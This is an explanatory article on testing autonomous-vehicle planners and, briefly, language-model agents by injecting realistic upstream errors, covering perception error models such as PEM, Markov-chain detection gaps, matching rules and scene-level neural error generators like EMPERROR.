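# Injecting realistic upstream errors to test the components that depend on them

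## Background: why a component is tested on another component's errors

Many AI systems are chains of components in which each component works from the output of the one before it. In a self-driving car, a detector turns camera images and laser scans into a list of nearby objects, and a planner uses the list to choose the car's path. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a web search or a database query, and uses the results to choose its next action. The detector and the tools are upstream components, while the planner and the agent are downstream components that often have no second source to check their inputs against.

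Upstream components make mistakes, and a downstream component that does well on correct inputs can do badly on wrong ones. To find out how badly, testers inject errors, which means deliberately feeding the downstream component wrong inputs. They can invent the errors, or they can record the real upstream component's mistakes, fit a statistical model (an error model) to them, and use that model to generate the inputs during the test.

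In March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in poor light. The investigation found that the car's decision-making could not handle realistic perception errors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) argues from this case that whether perception or decision-making is adequate depends on the other, so the two must be tested together.

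### Origins

The practice comes from dependable computing, the study of machines that have to keep working when parts of them break. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype to check whether its built-in safeguards worked. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997), in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, described probes that forced voltages onto chip pins, radiation sources that flipped bits inside processors, and software that overwrote memory. Christmansson, Hiller and Rimén (1998), in *An Experimental Comparison of Fault and Error Injection*, compared injecting faults, which are the defects themselves, with injecting only errors, the wrong values that defects leave behind. They tested the computer of a cable barrier that stops landing aircraft. Preparing a set of software bugs took about 120 times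 as long as preparing a set of wrong values, but the two methods produced different patterns of failure. The weight and speed of the aircraft influenced the kind of failure more than the type of bug did, but less than the type of wrong value did.

Speech researchers began using error models because they lacked data. A spoken dialogue system that learns by trial and error needs several thousand conversations, so Pietquin and Renals (2002), in *ASR System Modeling for Automatic Evaluation and Optimization of Dialogue Systems*, put a simulated speech recogniser between a simulated customer and a system that sold computers. For each item the customer mentioned, their program drew a random number between 0 and 1. If the number was below the recogniser's error rate, the program swapped the item for another of the same sort and attached a confidence score typical of mistakes. Otherwise it passed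 the item on with a score typical of correct recognition. The system learned to prefer questions whose answers the recogniser handled well, such as memory size rather than brand. Stuttle, Williams and Young (2004), in *A framework for dialogue data collection with a simulated ASR channel*, similarly added sound-alike mistakes to typed text. A later review, *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (2019), sorts such methods by the level at which the errors enter: audio, phoneme, text or meaning. Errors can also be added at different levels in driving. Piazzoni and colleagues introduced the term "perception error model" (PEM) in 2020 for a model of a vehicle's sensors and perception software taken together. A PEM corresponds to the meaning level, because it puts errors directly into the finished list of objects.

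### The true world, the perceived world and the response

Piazzoni and colleagues write W for the true world, by which they mean the set of objects around the car. Each object has a class, such as vehicle or pedestrian, and a box that gives its position, orientation and size. Sensors and perception software turn W into a list of perceived objects, W + E, where E is the error. The car's response R then comes from its driving policy DP, which is the planner in a broad sense:

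R = DP(W + E)

The plus sign is shorthand. The true and the perceived list can differ in length, so E has to cover additions and deletions as well as wrong numbers. A perception error model is any function that takes the true world and generates what the real system might have reported:

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

It replaces everything that produces the object list: the cameras, laser scanner, radar and the software that interprets their data. In a simulator, W is known exactly because the simulator placed the objects. The notation also works for agents. W could be the true contents of a customer database, W + E the answer a lookup tool returned, and R the agent's next action.

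A detector's accuracy score does not settle whether the car is safe, because the usual scores compare W + E with W and leave DP out. If the detector mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian and the car brakes, the score drops but nobody is hurt. In another scene, the same confusion could be fatal. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, similarly criticise driving systems built from separate modules, where perception may optimise detection metrics that have little to do with planning.

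### Kinds of perception error

A detector can miss a real object (a false negative), report one that does not exist (a false positive), assign the wrong class, or get the position, size, heading or speed wrong. The boundaries between these errors are partly conventional, because someone has to decide how closely a reported box must match a real one to count as the same object. A common rule for cars is that the overlap of the two boxes must be at least 70% of the space they cover together. Under that rule, a car reported a metre too far to the left can count as both a false negative and a false positive.

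Errors also change over time. In their 2020 experiments, Piazzoni and colleagues bypassed the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and fed the system object lists from hand-made error models in a driving simulator. In one set of runs, the car followed another vehicle towards a red light while the error model hid that vehicle for stretches of varying length. The share of runs without a collision rose until the car detected the vehicle about 75% of the time, then stopped rising. The length of the gaps in detection mattered far more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision as long as each gap was short.

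A second set of runs involved a pedestrian. Random noise in the pedestrian's position, with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the distance, made little difference to safety. In one of the two situations the car failed even with perfect inputs, so that failure can hardly be attributed to the noise. Tracking errors did make a difference, though a frame-by-frame detection score would not register them. The model reported the pedestrian in every frame but, at random, failed to identify it as the same pedestrian as before. Apollo then treated the pedestrian as a new obstacle with no known speed. As the chance of such an error approached one half, the planner could no longer predict where the pedestrian was heading and did not brake, much as in the 2018 crash.

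The experimenters chose the parameters of these error models themselves. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, later fitted a model of this kind to recorded data. Modern detectors also produce error patterns that a model misses if it describes each object separately. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, point to duplicates, where a camera-based detector reports one car several times at different depths along the line of sight, and to errors shared by a whole group of objects.

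### Four ways to test the downstream component

Driving the real car is the most direct test of a planner, but *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) notes that it is costly, risky and hard to repeat. There are four ways to test the planner off the road, and they differ in where its inputs come from.

The easiest option is to give the planner the true scene, W. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* that a test engineer can sketch such a scene in minutes. Most work on learned planners has assumed inputs of this kind. The result is an upper bound on real performance, because the planner never brakes hard for an object that isn't there and never has to be cautious where a parked truck might hide someone. Wong and colleagues took the scenes in which a planner's path ended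 in a collision when it used the outputs of real perception and prediction software, and ran them again with perfect inputs. The perfect-input test caught 58% of these collisions for one planner and 32% for a simpler one that only follows the car ahead.

Replaying recordings exposes the planner to the detector's real errors. The tester runs logged sensor data through the real detector, passes the output to the planner, and compares the planned path with what the human driver did. This is efficient once the recordings exist, and the images are real. But the cameras recorded only the view from the human driver's path. If the planner steers half a metre to the side, there is no image from the new position, and the other drivers still react to the car's recorded position. Replay has the same limitation for agents, because the log contains no response to a query that nobody sent in the recorded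 session.

A simulator can generate the missing views by rendering camera images and laser returns from the car's current position, which the real perception software then processes. The errors therefore come from the real detector, although it is looking at synthetic images. Piazzoni and colleagues object that the heavy computation gets in the way of real-time tests, and Wong and colleagues that cameras, laser scanners, radar and ultrasonic sensors must all be simulated consistently with one another. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, started with two towns built by artists and 4.3 km of drivable road. Newer methods reconstruct scenes from real driving logs, but failures in these scenes can be hard to attribute. *RECAST* (2026) ran one unchanged planner through encounters with another vehicle and got different outcomes depending on how the simulator rendered that vehicle. A crash in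 such a test may be the fault of the planner, the detector or the rendering.

With an error model, the simulator does not need to produce images. It passes W to the model, which returns a flawed object list using a small fraction of the computation, from any position the car reaches. To fit the model, someone first needs sensor recordings with reliable labels and has to run the real perception software over them. The test will miss errors that the recordings do not contain or that the model's form cannot express. The method also needs an interface at which to inject errors. A modular driving system has one in its object list, and an agent has one wherever a tool result enters the conversation, but a network that maps camera images directly to steering has none. Finally, the planner has to behave the same way with the model as it does with the real sensors. For a model fitted to real data,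 this is hard to confirm without physical tests.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner runs on recorded inputs and the tester scores each planned path, but the plan doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, the scene changes accordingly, and the planner has to respond to the resulting situation. Replay is inherently open-loop. The other three methods can run either way, and some tests combine the two. For example, *DriveE2E* (2025) generates new sensor views for the car under test, while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded paths without reacting.

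Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners both ways in nuPlan, a simulator that gives planners perfect perception. The most common open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The mismatch was partly due to the choice of measure. Scores based instead on the simulated consequences of a single planned path, such as collisions and progress, accounted for about 70% of the variance in closed-loop scores (R² = 0.7). Adding a second stage, in which each planner planned again from positions the car might have drifted to, raised the figure to 80%. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a more severe case from closed-loop versions of standard crash tests with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. UniAD and VAD, two well-known networks that plan directly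 from camera images, collided in 89% and 93% of the runs.

An open-loop test can overstate or understate the harm an injected error does. A missed pedestrian may ruin the plan for an instant but do no harm, because the next frame corrects the plan before the car has moved much. An open-loop test still counts this as a failure. A small error that nudges the car towards the kerb, where the detector works less well, may do harm even though it looks harmless in an open-loop test.

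### Arbitrary, realistic and worst-case errors

Results also depend on which errors the tester injects. Arbitrary noise, which shifts every box by a random amount and deletes some boxes at random, is the easiest to produce. Wong and colleagues found that such noise can make a simulation less realistic than no noise at all. They measured how far a planner's path in simulation strayed from the path it chose on real perception outputs. Three seconds ahead, the gap was 9.5 cm with perfect inputs and 15.9 cm with Gaussian noise, even though the noise model deleted objects at the real system's miss rate. Noise drawn from a distribution fitted to the real errors did no better, at 18.0 cm, because it still affected all objects alike, while real detectors fail more on some objects, such as half-hidden pedestrians. The team's best model took the layout of the scene into account and reduced the gap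 to 5.6 cm.

Speech researchers had encountered this sixteen years earlier. Stuttle and colleagues fed three kinds of flawed transcript to a program that extracts meaning from sentences: real recogniser output, text with words replaced, dropped or inserted at fixed random rates, and text corrupted by their model of confusable sounds. At equal word error rates, the random corruption did much more damage than the real errors. The effect of the sound-based corruption matched that of the real errors reasonably closely but was slightly milder. Stuttle and colleagues suspected this was because real errors depend on one another, while the random method treated every word separately.

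Estimating how a system will perform in service requires realistic errors that occur at the right frequencies. Injecting errors does not reveal those frequencies. Hsueh and colleagues warned that injection cannot provide measures such as the mean time between failures, which have to come from observing systems in operation.

In worst-case testing, the tester searches among errors the real detector could plausibly make for the ones that do the most harm. Hanselmann and colleagues raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85% in this way. A collision found by such a search exposes a real weakness in the planner, but it does not show how often a detector on the road would make that error.

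## Fitting an error model from recorded perception outputs

Modeling a detector's errors requires two records of the same drive, one of the objects actually present and one of the objects the perception software reported. In *PEM*, Piazzoni and colleagues assembled both records from public data and open-source software, fitted an error model to the differences, and ran a planner on the model's output in a simulator. The model is small enough to describe in full, and most of its weaknesses result from specific, identifiable choices.

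### Recording the errors

The true objects come from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with raw data from the car's cameras, radars and laser scanner (lidar). Human annotators drew labelled boxes around the road users in two frames per second of recording, and these boxes serve as the ground truth, W.

The dataset does not include any perception system's errors, so Piazzoni and colleagues had to generate some. They converted the sensor data into the message format of Apollo, the driving system from their 2020 experiments, replayed each scene through Apollo's perception software as if the car were on the road, and logged the object lists it produced. This gave them a true list and a perceived list for every annotated instant. By varying which sensors' data they fed in, they obtained three sets of these pairs: front camera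 alone, lidar alone, and camera, lidar and radar together.

These errors come from a hypothetical vehicle that combines Apollo's software with the sensors of a car that Apollo's developers did not build. Some of the errors may be due to that mismatch rather than to any inherent weakness of cameras or lidar.

The labels have limits too. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) covers the decisions that determine what counts as a perception error, with nuScenes as one of two worked cases. In nuScenes, an object needs at least one lidar or radar return to be labeled. If no beam reached a pedestrian behind a van, the pedestrian is missing from W, and the software's failure to report them does not count as a miss. The instructions also leave the exact box to annotators' best judgement, and the dataset's makers have published no statistics on box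 accuracy.

### Matching reports to objects

The recorded reports and the list of real objects carry no cross-references, so the modeller has to pair reports with objects before measuring any error. Piazzoni and colleagues paired a report with an object only if they were within 10 m of each other. That limit is generous compared with the nuScenes tracking benchmark, which allows 2 m between box centres and also requires the same class. Piazzoni and colleagues warn that every setting in the pairing step changes the resulting error model.

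Suppose a pedestrian stands 40 m ahead and the camera software reports one at 46 m. Under the 10 m rule, this is a detection with a 15% distance error. Under a 2 m rule, it is two errors, a missed pedestrian and a phantom one. Piazzoni's model cannot generate phantoms, so under the stricter rule it would keep only the miss. The planner in the simulator would then receive no pedestrian, while the planner in the real car received one slightly too far away. Stricter matching lowers the fitted detection rate and shrinks the fitted position errors.

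The loose rule therefore has some advantage for a model without phantoms, but it can match unrelated objects and detections. Hoss gives the example of a missed cyclist and an unrelated false detection nearby, which a loose threshold merges into a single correct detection. In the fitted model, that pair would appear as a large position error that the detector never made.

Distance between centres is also a poor guide for long vehicles. Hoss describes a truck whose rear end is the only part the sensors detect. The reported box may fit the rear end well, but its centre is metres from the truck's centre. The 2 m rule therefore counts one miss and one phantom, even though only the rear end matters to a car driving behind the truck.

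If the software reports the same pedestrian twice, the second report counts as a phantom under a one-to-one matching rule, but not as an error under a many-to-one rule, which allows several reports to share one object. In a dense crowd, each box has many possible matches, so testers need an algorithm that minimises the total distance over all pairs.

The measured error also depends on the time at which the tester compares the perceived list with the ground truth. Using the moment when the sensors took the data is straightforward, but it leaves out the software's computing time, a delay the planner still has to cope with on the road. An object moving at 15 m/s relative to the car covers 1.5 m in a tenth of a second. To keep the delay in the error, Hoss suggests stamping the list with the time at which it reaches the planner.

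### Reference positions from a drone

Ground truth from the car's own sensors has the same blind spots as those sensors. If a van hides a cyclist from the lidar, anyone who labels the lidar data will miss the cyclist too. Satellite receivers on the other vehicles avoid this problem but cover only road users who take part in the experiment. In *Using Drones as Reference Sensors for Neural-Networks-Based Modeling of Automotive Perception Errors*, Krajewski, Hoss and colleagues (2020) filmed traffic from a drone hovering over the area that a lidar system was scanning, then used software to extract each vehicle's path from the video. They collected eight hours of simultaneous drone and lidar recordings at one intersection.

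Hoss, who worked on both studies, later described the set-up in more detail. The test car stood still on a pavement. Each pixel of the drone's video covered about 2 cm of ground, and both systems recorded 25 frames a second. Aligning the drone's coordinates with the lidar's introduced an error of about 0.1 m, and synchronising the two recordings introduced about 0.14 m on average. The lidar itself measures range to within 10 cm. Some of the smaller deviations in the data may therefore be the drone's errors rather than the lidar's.

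The drone study also differed from Piazzoni's in matching whole tracks, where a track is the path of one car over time. It accepted a pair of tracks if the car's two recorded centres were less than 1.5 m apart on average while the car was in plain view. This excluded any track that was 2 m off throughout, so the model could not learn errors of that kind. The study covered only cars and did not compute misses, so its model describes the lidar system's errors on cars it detected but not how often it missed one.

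For the cars the lidar detected, Krajewski and colleagues modelled the errors in its full description of the vehicle as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions that also captures how the errors vary together. A neural network computed the mean and spread from the car's true state, so the model didn't need fixed zones. However, the team had to adapt the training to get consistent results for states with few recordings.

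### Seven numbers per zone

Piazzoni and colleagues divided the area around the car into zones, formed by rings 10 m deep and sectors of 30 degrees. Within each zone, they grouped objects by how much of each object is visible from the car, using the four nuScenes visibility bands: below 40%, 40 to 60%, 60 to 80%, and above 80%. Each combination of zone and visibility band has its own error model with seven parameters.

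Two of the parameters determine whether the software reports the object. They define a two-state Markov chain (detected or missed), a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The parameter p is the chance that an object missed in one frame will be detected in the next, and q is the chance that a detected object will be missed in the next. The long-run detection rate is p / (p + q), and a gap in detection lasts 1/p frames on average. Both parameters can be estimated from the pairs by counting. The estimate of p is the fraction of frames with a missed object that are followed by a detection, and q is estimated the same way from the frames with a detected object.

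The other five parameters describe the position error of a detected object. The model expresses it as a ratio of distances and a difference of angles:

distance error = reported distance / true distance

angle error = reported angle − true angle

The ratio lets the error in metres grow with distance. A value of 1.05 puts an object 2 m too far away at 40 m and 0.5 m too far away at 10 m. The two errors together follow a Gaussian with two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. The means allow for bias, such as when a camera places everything too far away.

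For each true object in the simulator, the model looks up the zone and visibility, draws a new detection state based on the previous one and, if the object is detected, draws a distance ratio and an angle error. The resulting list goes to the planner.

#### Why the gaps need a model of their own

Suppose the recordings for one zone contain 1,000 pairs of consecutive frames. The detector finds the object in the first frame of 900 pairs, and in 10 of those it loses the object in the second frame. It misses the object in the first frame of the other 100 pairs, and in 10 of those it finds the object in the second. The Markov chain then has a recovery probability of p = 10/100 = 0.1 and a loss probability of q = 10/900 ≈ 0.011, and the detection rate is 90%.

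A tester who knew only the 90% might treat the frames as independent. The probability that ten given frames in a row are all misses would then be

0.1^10 = 10^−10

In the Markov chain, the first of the ten frames is a miss with the same probability of 0.1. Each of the other nine follows a miss, and so is itself a miss with probability 0.9:

0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.039

The second result is almost 400 million times the first. At ten frames a second, a ten-frame gap lasts one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. Both models have a detection rate of 90%, but with independent frames a gap of at least one second would begin about once in 35 years of continuous observation, while in the Markov chain one begins every 26 seconds on average.

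Piazzoni and colleagues used the same kind of chain in their 2020 car-following runs. They set the values by hand, with detection rates from 0 to 100% and an average time in each state of up to 10 seconds. Because the chain has two parameters, they could separate the effect of the detection rate from that of the longest undetected interval, which mattered much more. In *PEM*, they say more cautiously that long gaps "may generate slightly higher safety concerns" than scattered ones.

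The nuScenes annotations are half a second apart, so the counts describe half-second steps. If a simulator advanced the chain ten times a second with the same p, the average gap would shrink to a fifth of its proper length. The data also omit any gap that begins and ends between two annotations.

#### Borrowing from neighbouring zones

Dividing the area this finely leaves some zones with almost no data. A grid reaching 100 m, for instance, would have 120 zones, giving 480 combinations of zone and visibility and 3,360 parameters. Fitting each combination separately would also ignore that a detector probably behaves similarly 45 m and 55 m ahead.

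Piazzoni and colleagues therefore used a conditional autoregressive model, a technique from the statistics of maps, where researchers use it for things like regional pollution levels. It starts from the assumption that a parameter y in zone c is close to the values of the same parameter in the adjacent zones:

y_c ~ Normal(α × Σ b_cn y_n, 1/τ)

The weights b_cn select the zones n that share an edge with c and have the same visibility band. The factor α scales the neighbours' influence, and the variance 1/τ sets how far y_c can differ from them. A zone with many recorded objects gets the value its own data support, while a zone with none gets the average of its neighbours.

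The smoothing is sensible, but it hides where the data are sparse. The fitting procedure keeps only the most probable value of each parameter, so the simulation treats a detection rate estimated from three objects the same as one estimated from three thousand. A planner's failure in a sparsely recorded zone could therefore be due more to the smoothing than to the detector.

### Errors that drift: the earlier models

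The Markov chain makes the chance of missing an object depend on whether it was missed in the previous frame, but position errors are independent from frame to frame, apart from the bias that all objects in the zone share. If the distance error has a standard deviation of 5%, two successive reported distances to a pedestrian standing still 40 m away would typically differ by almost 3 m.

Real errors drift more slowly, a problem researchers had worked on before *PEM*. *Statistical Sensor Modelling for Autonomous Driving Using Autoregressive Input-Output HMMs* (Listo Zec, Mohammadiha and Schliep, 2018) modelled the errors of a Volvo sensor system that combined radar and camera, with a lidar on the same car as the reference. It used about 12,000 tracks of individual objects from European country roads and motorways, and focused on the error in distance along the road.

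The first model tried was an ordinary hidden Markov model, which switches at random between a few unobserved states, each with its own distribution of errors. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, measured how closely the generated errors matched the recorded ones. The errors overall matched fairly well, at 0.14, but the changes from one frame to the next matched much less well, at 0.27, so the model reproduced the sizes of the errors better than their order.

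They addressed this with an autoregressive input-output hidden Markov model, in which the average error in each state depends on the error in the previous frame. Both the errors and the switching between states also depend on circumstances such as the car's speed and the length of the other vehicle. The distance for all errors together barely changed, ending at 0.13, but the distance for the frame-to-frame changes fell to 0.15. The position errors in *PEM* are modelled like those in the simpler model, so they probably have the same fault.

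A year later, *Recurrent Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks for Autonomous Driving Sensor Modelling* (Arnelid, Listo Zec and Mohammadiha) replaced the Markov model with two recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from frame to frame. One network generates sequences of errors, and the other learns to distinguish them from recorded sequences. Training them against each other improves both. The two distances fell again, to 0.082 for all errors together and 0.110 for the changes.

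However, every sequence the networks generated began with a stretch that looked unlike the recorded data and varied little between objects, because a network needs several frames of input before its memory is useful. This error matters when testing a planner, since the car may have to start braking in the first frames after a pedestrian steps into view.

Their results also show that a score can easily be misleading. An older version of the network matched the recorded sequences more closely point by point, with a root mean squared error of 0.448 against 0.503 for the newer version. Arnelid and colleagues explain that the older version stayed near the average and left out the fluctuations. Its distance for all errors together was 0.337. Testers want the fluctuations because an error model that always predicts the average error would never give a planner an unexpected one.

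Neither of these models covers missed objects, and neither team ran a planner on its model's output. The models are hard to compare with other work because, as Piazzoni and colleagues point out, most sensor error models rely on private data. It is also unclear how complex an error model needs to be. In *Comparing a Linear Filter with a ML-based Approach for Modeling Perception Errors*, Sigl, Lebherz and colleagues (2022) found that a simple linear filter and a machine-learning model could each considerably narrow the gap between the ground truth and a vehicle's sensor output.

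### Phantoms and other omissions

The biggest omission in *PEM* is the phantom object. It models what happens to each true object in turn, so it cannot add an object that isn't there. The fit excludes reported objects that the matching step couldn't pair with a true one. A planner that brakes hard for every phantom, or swerves when a single car is reported twice, could therefore pass every test that uses this model.

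Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their approach, which requires the modeller to define each type of error explicitly. A simulator that renders sensor data for the real perception software produces phantoms without anyone having to describe them. They reply that somebody would still have to check whether those phantoms are realistic, which requires knowing how often real ones occur and why. This is a fair point about the alternative, but their model still leaves out the real phantoms recorded in Apollo's logs.

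It also leaves out errors in size and class. More surprisingly, it leaves out tracking errors, even though these kept the car from braking for the pedestrian in the 2020 experiments.

The model also draws each object's errors independently, although low sun may make the detector miss every object ahead at once. If the detector misses each of two adjacent pedestrians in 10% of frames, independent draws omit both in 1% of frames. But if glare causes all the misses and hides both pedestrians together, the detector misses both in 10% of frames, and the planner faces an apparently empty crossing ten times as often. Neural networks that generate the errors of a whole scene together can represent these correlations.

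The fitted model has no separate parameters for rain, fog or darkness, and could capture their effects only from recordings made in those conditions. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that simulated sensors have the same limitation, because their developers need the same recordings to tune them.

### Driving on the fitted errors

For the closed-loop test, Piazzoni and colleagues connected the error model to SVL, an open-source driving simulator, and let the decision-making part of Apollo 5.0 drive. They set up three situations. In the first, the car travels 400 m along a straight road before a pedestrian walks out in front of it, timed so that the car hits them unless it reacts. In the second, the car comes up behind a vehicle doing 7 m/s and can either follow it to a traffic light 500 m ahead or overtake. The third combines the two, so the vehicle in front may hide the pedestrian.

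Each situation ran 500 times with each of the three fitted models, and another 250 times with perfect perception for comparison. The authors recorded the smallest distance between the car and the obstacle in each run and regarded anything under 1 m as being as serious as a collision. The share of runs that came that close was as follows:

| Sensors | Pedestrian crossing | Vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
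| Front camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These failures would have been hard to predict from detection rates. Straight ahead of the car, the camera's detection rate fell more slowly with distance than that of either other set-up. In the runs with the crossing pedestrian, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did. Piazzoni and colleagues traced the failures to large position errors, which kept the planner from detecting the impending collision.

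The 10 m matching rule probably influences this explanation. It counts objects with large position errors as detected, where a 2 m rule would have counted many of them as missed. The camera might have done badly under either rule, but under the stricter one the explanation would have been its detection rate instead. So the near-collisions may be a solid result for this combination of software and sensors, while the diagnosis depends partly on the modellers' choice of matching rule.

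The paper says the combined situation was safer because two potential obstacles made the car drive more slowly. The camera result improves clearly compared with the pedestrian alone, from 99.2% to 59.0%. Compared with the vehicle alone, it improves by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce between two sets of 500 runs.

A set-up with no failures in 500 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. That rate would mean about one near-collision for every 170 pedestrians who step into the road, which would be unacceptable in traffic.

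The camera result also seems inconsistent with the 2020 experiments of Piazzoni and colleagues, in which position noise did little harm. The two studies used different versions of Apollo, which may account for some of the discrepancy. Their error models also differed. The earlier noise scattered the reported positions evenly around the true one, with a spread that the experimenters chose, whereas the fitted model can have a constant bias and takes its spread from the recordings. If this difference explains the results, the tests with hand-made errors wrongly suggested that the planner could handle the position errors a real camera system makes.

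## Neural networks that generate the errors of a whole scene

The model that Piazzoni and colleagues fitted returns at most one report per true object, so it cannot produce duplicates or phantoms. If a detector reports a single van twice, at 30 m and at 34 m, the model can reproduce only one of those reports. Replacing the zones with a neural network does not remove this limit as long as the network still handles each object separately.

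Drawing each object's errors independently distorts shared position errors as well as shared misses. Suppose six cars are parked along a kerb, and the detector misplaces them sideways with a standard deviation of 30 cm. If the error has a single cause, the whole row shifts together and appears too far into the lane half the time. If each car's error is drawn separately, each error still has the right standard deviation, but at least one car appears too far into the lane in 98% of frames, so the lane almost always looks too narrow to the planner. On average, the car shifted furthest towards the lane appears 38 cm too far out.

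Phantoms can greatly affect a planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) describes a test of PDM-Closed, a planner for the nuPlan simulator, on the objects that a low-compute detector and a full detector would report in 1,440 recorded traffic situations. The planner's safety loss changed in 45 of them, but in only 6 without the phantoms. The ratio of 45 to 6 may be too high, because the test gave every phantom a speed of zero, and stationary objects are especially disruptive in moving traffic.

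Testers can add phantoms by hand. In *Driving Through Ghosts* (2020), a phantom appeared near the car with a probability of 10%, and phantoms typically lasted two or three frames in the tests. But this method does not ensure that phantoms appear where a real detector would report them. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) leaves phantoms to future work, on the grounds that their causes often lie outside the list of road users.

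### Overhead drawings as input

Wong and colleagues, most of them at Uber's self-driving research group, gave the network the whole scene as a stack of overhead drawings. One set marks the ground that each class of road user occupies, from half a second in the past to three seconds in the future. Another marks the areas hidden from the car, which a simple ray-casting program computes. The rest show lane boundaries and drivable surfaces from a detailed map.

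A convolutional network, the standard type for images, turns the drawings into a coarser grid of features. It outputs a box and a confidence score at every point of the grid, and a clean-up step removes boxes that duplicate a higher-scoring one. Since a box can appear anywhere, the network needs no separate mechanism for phantoms and misses. A second part of the network predicts where each reported object will go over the next three seconds, because PnPNet, the system that Wong's team imitated, outputs predicted paths as well as boxes.

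The network takes drawings of future positions as input. These positions are known in a scripted scenario, but in a closed-loop test other drivers react to the car, so their future positions aren't yet determined when the network needs them.

To train the network to imitate PnPNet, the team ran PnPNet on recorded lidar data and penalised differences between the two models' outputs. They had trained PnPNet itself on separate recordings. Most of the evaluation used ATG4D, a collection of 6,500 scenarios from North American cities, each 25 seconds long.

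#### Agreement with the real system

The first comparison used average precision to measure how well each simulation reproduced PnPNet's boxes. This score reaches 100% when a simulation reproduces every box and ranks them all above any extras. For vehicles, with a required overlap of 70%, the whole-scene network scored 82.3%. A network that perturbs each object separately scored 70.4%, and the true boxes, with no simulated errors, scored 56.9%. On nuScenes the two networks were closer, at 59.1% and 55.0%, with the true boxes at 39.0%.

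The true boxes score lower partly because of how average precision is calculated. It depends on ranking boxes by confidence, and true boxes have no confidence scores, so the team ranked them at random. The share of PnPNet's boxes that a simulation reproduced does not depend on ranking. On this measure, for vehicles in ATG4D, the per-object network did no better than the true boxes (both reproduced 82.9%), while the whole-scene network reproduced 87.8%.

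A second comparison used planners. Besides the gaps between planned paths, it covered collisions, for which Wong and colleagues published two figures for each simulation: the share of real collisions that also occurred in simulation (recall), and the number of collisions common to both tests divided by the number that occurred in either (overlap). Here a "real" collision means that the path planned on PnPNet's outputs hit something within three seconds. For PLT, a planner trained on logs of human driving, the two figures imply the following counts per 100 real collisions:

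| Input to the planner | Reproduced | Missed | Occurred only in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | 58 | 42 | 10 |
| Gaussian noise | 93 | 7 | 169 |
| Noise fitted to all objects together | 94 | 6 | 271 |
| Per-object network | 64 | 36 | 10 |
| Whole-scene network | 74 | 26 | 14 |

Tests with crude noise catch nearly every real collision because the noise causes collisions everywhere. The whole-scene network is the best compromise between catching real collisions and avoiding false ones, but it still misses a quarter of the real ones.

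For the simpler car-following planner, the network reproduced 74 of every 100 real collisions and added 21 false ones. For perfect inputs to this planner, the published figures are a recall of 32.4% and an overlap of 52.9%. These cannot both be right, because overlap can never exceed recall. The same 52.9% appears for the other planner, which suggests a copying error and makes the recall figure more credible.

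The team also trained versions of the network with fewer inputs. Leaving out the map lowered average precision for pedestrians from 68.6% to 63.8%. Leaving out the drawings of hidden areas as well made almost no further difference, even though detectors tend to miss half-hidden objects. Presumably the network could infer from the other drawings which objects stood behind which.

#### One answer per scene

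The network has no random component. It returns the same boxes every time it receives the same scene, so 500 runs of one scenario just repeat the same test. If a real detector misses a half-hidden cyclist in three out of ten frames that look alike in the drawings, the network still gives one answer for all ten. A tester therefore cannot use it to estimate how often the planner fails in that situation, or to look for an unlucky but believable combination of errors. Keeping or dropping each box at random, according to its confidence score, would restore some variation, but each box would be drawn independently, so the errors would no longer be correlated.

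In *Perception Imitation*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2023) kept this general design but used a single frame as input. They also added a training penalty for mismatch between the overall distributions of generated and real errors. On nuScenes, their network's average precision was between 39% and 52% for three lidar detectors, compared with 27% to 38% for their retrained copy of Wong's network.

They then trained planners by trial and error in the CARLA simulator and tested them all driving on the real detector's output. The score was the distance covered before a collision. With the CenterPoint detector, planners trained on true boxes scored 217, those trained on the detector itself 273, and those trained on the imitation 271. With PointPillar, the corresponding scores were 209, 267 and 237, so the imitation closed only about half the gap. This is a closed-loop result, which Wong's team did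 not have, though it comes from one simple ring road with obstacle vehicles. The imitation is still deterministic, although Ju and colleagues concede that a detector's behaviour is partly random, since two copies trained with similar settings can behave slightly differently.

### EMPERROR: adding a random error pattern

Hanselmann and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen wanted a model that covers the whole scene and produces a different plausible output on each run. Their model, EMPERROR, is a transformer, a network whose layers use a mechanism called attention to pass information between all the items in a set. Here the items are queries, each a list of 256 numbers that stands for one possible detection.

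Most queries start from true objects. A small network converts each object's position, heading, size, motion and class into a query. This assumes that any reasonable detector finds most of the objects present, so the model only has to predict how each detection deviates from the truth. Another 128 queries start from values learned in training, which are the same for every scene. These queries can produce phantoms, duplicates or no detection at all.

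Each query also receives a latent variable, a set of 32 random numbers that determines which error pattern occurs. Training determines their effects. For example, one range of values might make a car appear too far away, and another might make it disappear.

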